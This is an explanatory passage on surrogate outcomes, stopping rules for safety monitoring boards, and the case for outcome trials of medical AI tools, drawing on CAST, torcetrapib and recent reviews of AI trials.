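It also assumes that the collection developers draw from includes the important dangers. A list of required measurements for cholesterol drugs would certainly have included blood pressure but might not have included aldosterone, the hormone that torcetrapib raised. Every list should include deaths, because counting them captures harm that nobody thought to look for.

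### Stopping rules and outcome trials

A safety board that reviews deaths while a trial is running, as in CAST and the torcetrapib trial, needs a rule for when to stop, because checking the data repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to mislead. If a board looks five times and reacts to any difference that would be significant at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore usually demand stronger evidence at early looks. For two groups of equal size, a quick measure of the evidence is:

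z = (deaths on treatment − deaths in control group) ÷ √(all deaths)

When researchers stopped the treatments, the z-score for harm was about 3.8 in CAST, 2.7 in the torcetrapib trial and 2.5 in ACCORD. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. Monitoring boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because patients in the trial may be harmed while the board waits for certainty.

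Schultzberg's audit monitor is the closest counterpart to a drug trial's stopping rule for AI products. It updates after every audited result, and it should keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the team checks it. AI is also easier to withdraw than a drug, because a company can switch off a program everywhere on the same day, while doctors kept prescribing drugs related to flecainide for years after CAST. But a stopping rule requires a control group and a count of outcomes, and few medical AI tools have both.

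*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies up to May 2026 in which AI tools had advised clinicians about real patients in general medicine. Six were randomised trials, and only one of those had deaths as its main outcome. The tools reliably improved the process of care. In one trial, patients with sepsis received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. In another, doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients instead of 1.6%. Faster antibiotics and extra diagnoses are surrogates too, although the sepsis trial also found that patients spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks.

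A newest and broader review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), found 54 randomised trials of AI tools of all kinds. Forty had positive results and one had a negative result. However, the review counts diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment as clinical outcomes, alongside symptoms and deaths, so the 40 positive results don't show how many tools helped patients feel better or live longer. None of the trials it describes followed patients for more than about a year, and the smallest had 20 participants. Trials like these could easily miss a harm like the one in CAST.

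*The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials used an outcome important to patients as their main outcome. It adds that AI models are easier to train on quick measurements such as cholesterol, because clinicians can collect many of them. Developers can therefore train AI on a weak surrogate from drug trials without anyone testing it again.

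### The cost of waiting

The strongest reason not to insist on outcome trials is that some of these tools probably save lives, and patients die while researchers collect data. In one study that Taj and colleagues include, a program predicted which hospital patients were about to deteriorate, and nurses in a remote centre reviewed its warnings and alerted ward staff. Compared with hospitals that did not yet have the program, 30-day mortality after a warning was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 eligible patients. If that estimate is right, delaying the program for 100,000 eligible patients would result in about 300 more deaths.

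The study was not randomised, so the hospitals might have differed in other ways. But the argument doesn't depend on this figure. Anyone who asks for a trial should admit that, if the tool works, some patients in the control group will die who could have lived. Doctors made the same argument against CAST, and they could have been right, although they turned out to be wrong about the drugs.

Hospitals can often run a randomised trial of a tool while they introduce it. The program reached 19 hospitals in stages, as most hospital software does. If the hospitals had drawn lots for their place in the queue, the rollout would have been a randomised trial, and patients would have waited no longer on average. The FDA has moved towards a similar compromise for drugs. According to *SurroPilot* (2026), the agency's recent draft guidance says that it expects the confirmatory trial to have begun by the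 time it grants accelerated approval. Regulators could likewise expect a confirmatory trial to be under way when they let hospitals use an AI tool because it improves a marker.

How long patients have to wait also depends on the disease. Sepsis kills within weeks, so a trial could have its result a month after the last patient joined. To detect a reduction in deaths from 20% to 18% of patients, it would need about 6,000 patients in each group. Since such a trial is feasible, researchers have little reason to judge a sepsis system by lactate instead of deaths. A program that manages cholesterol might need a decade to show whether it prevents deaths, and few people would wait that long. Until then, its designers could restrict it to drugs that have already passed outcome trials, and health services could compare deaths among its patients with those in a randomly chosen control group, as Medicare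 may be able to do under ACCESS.
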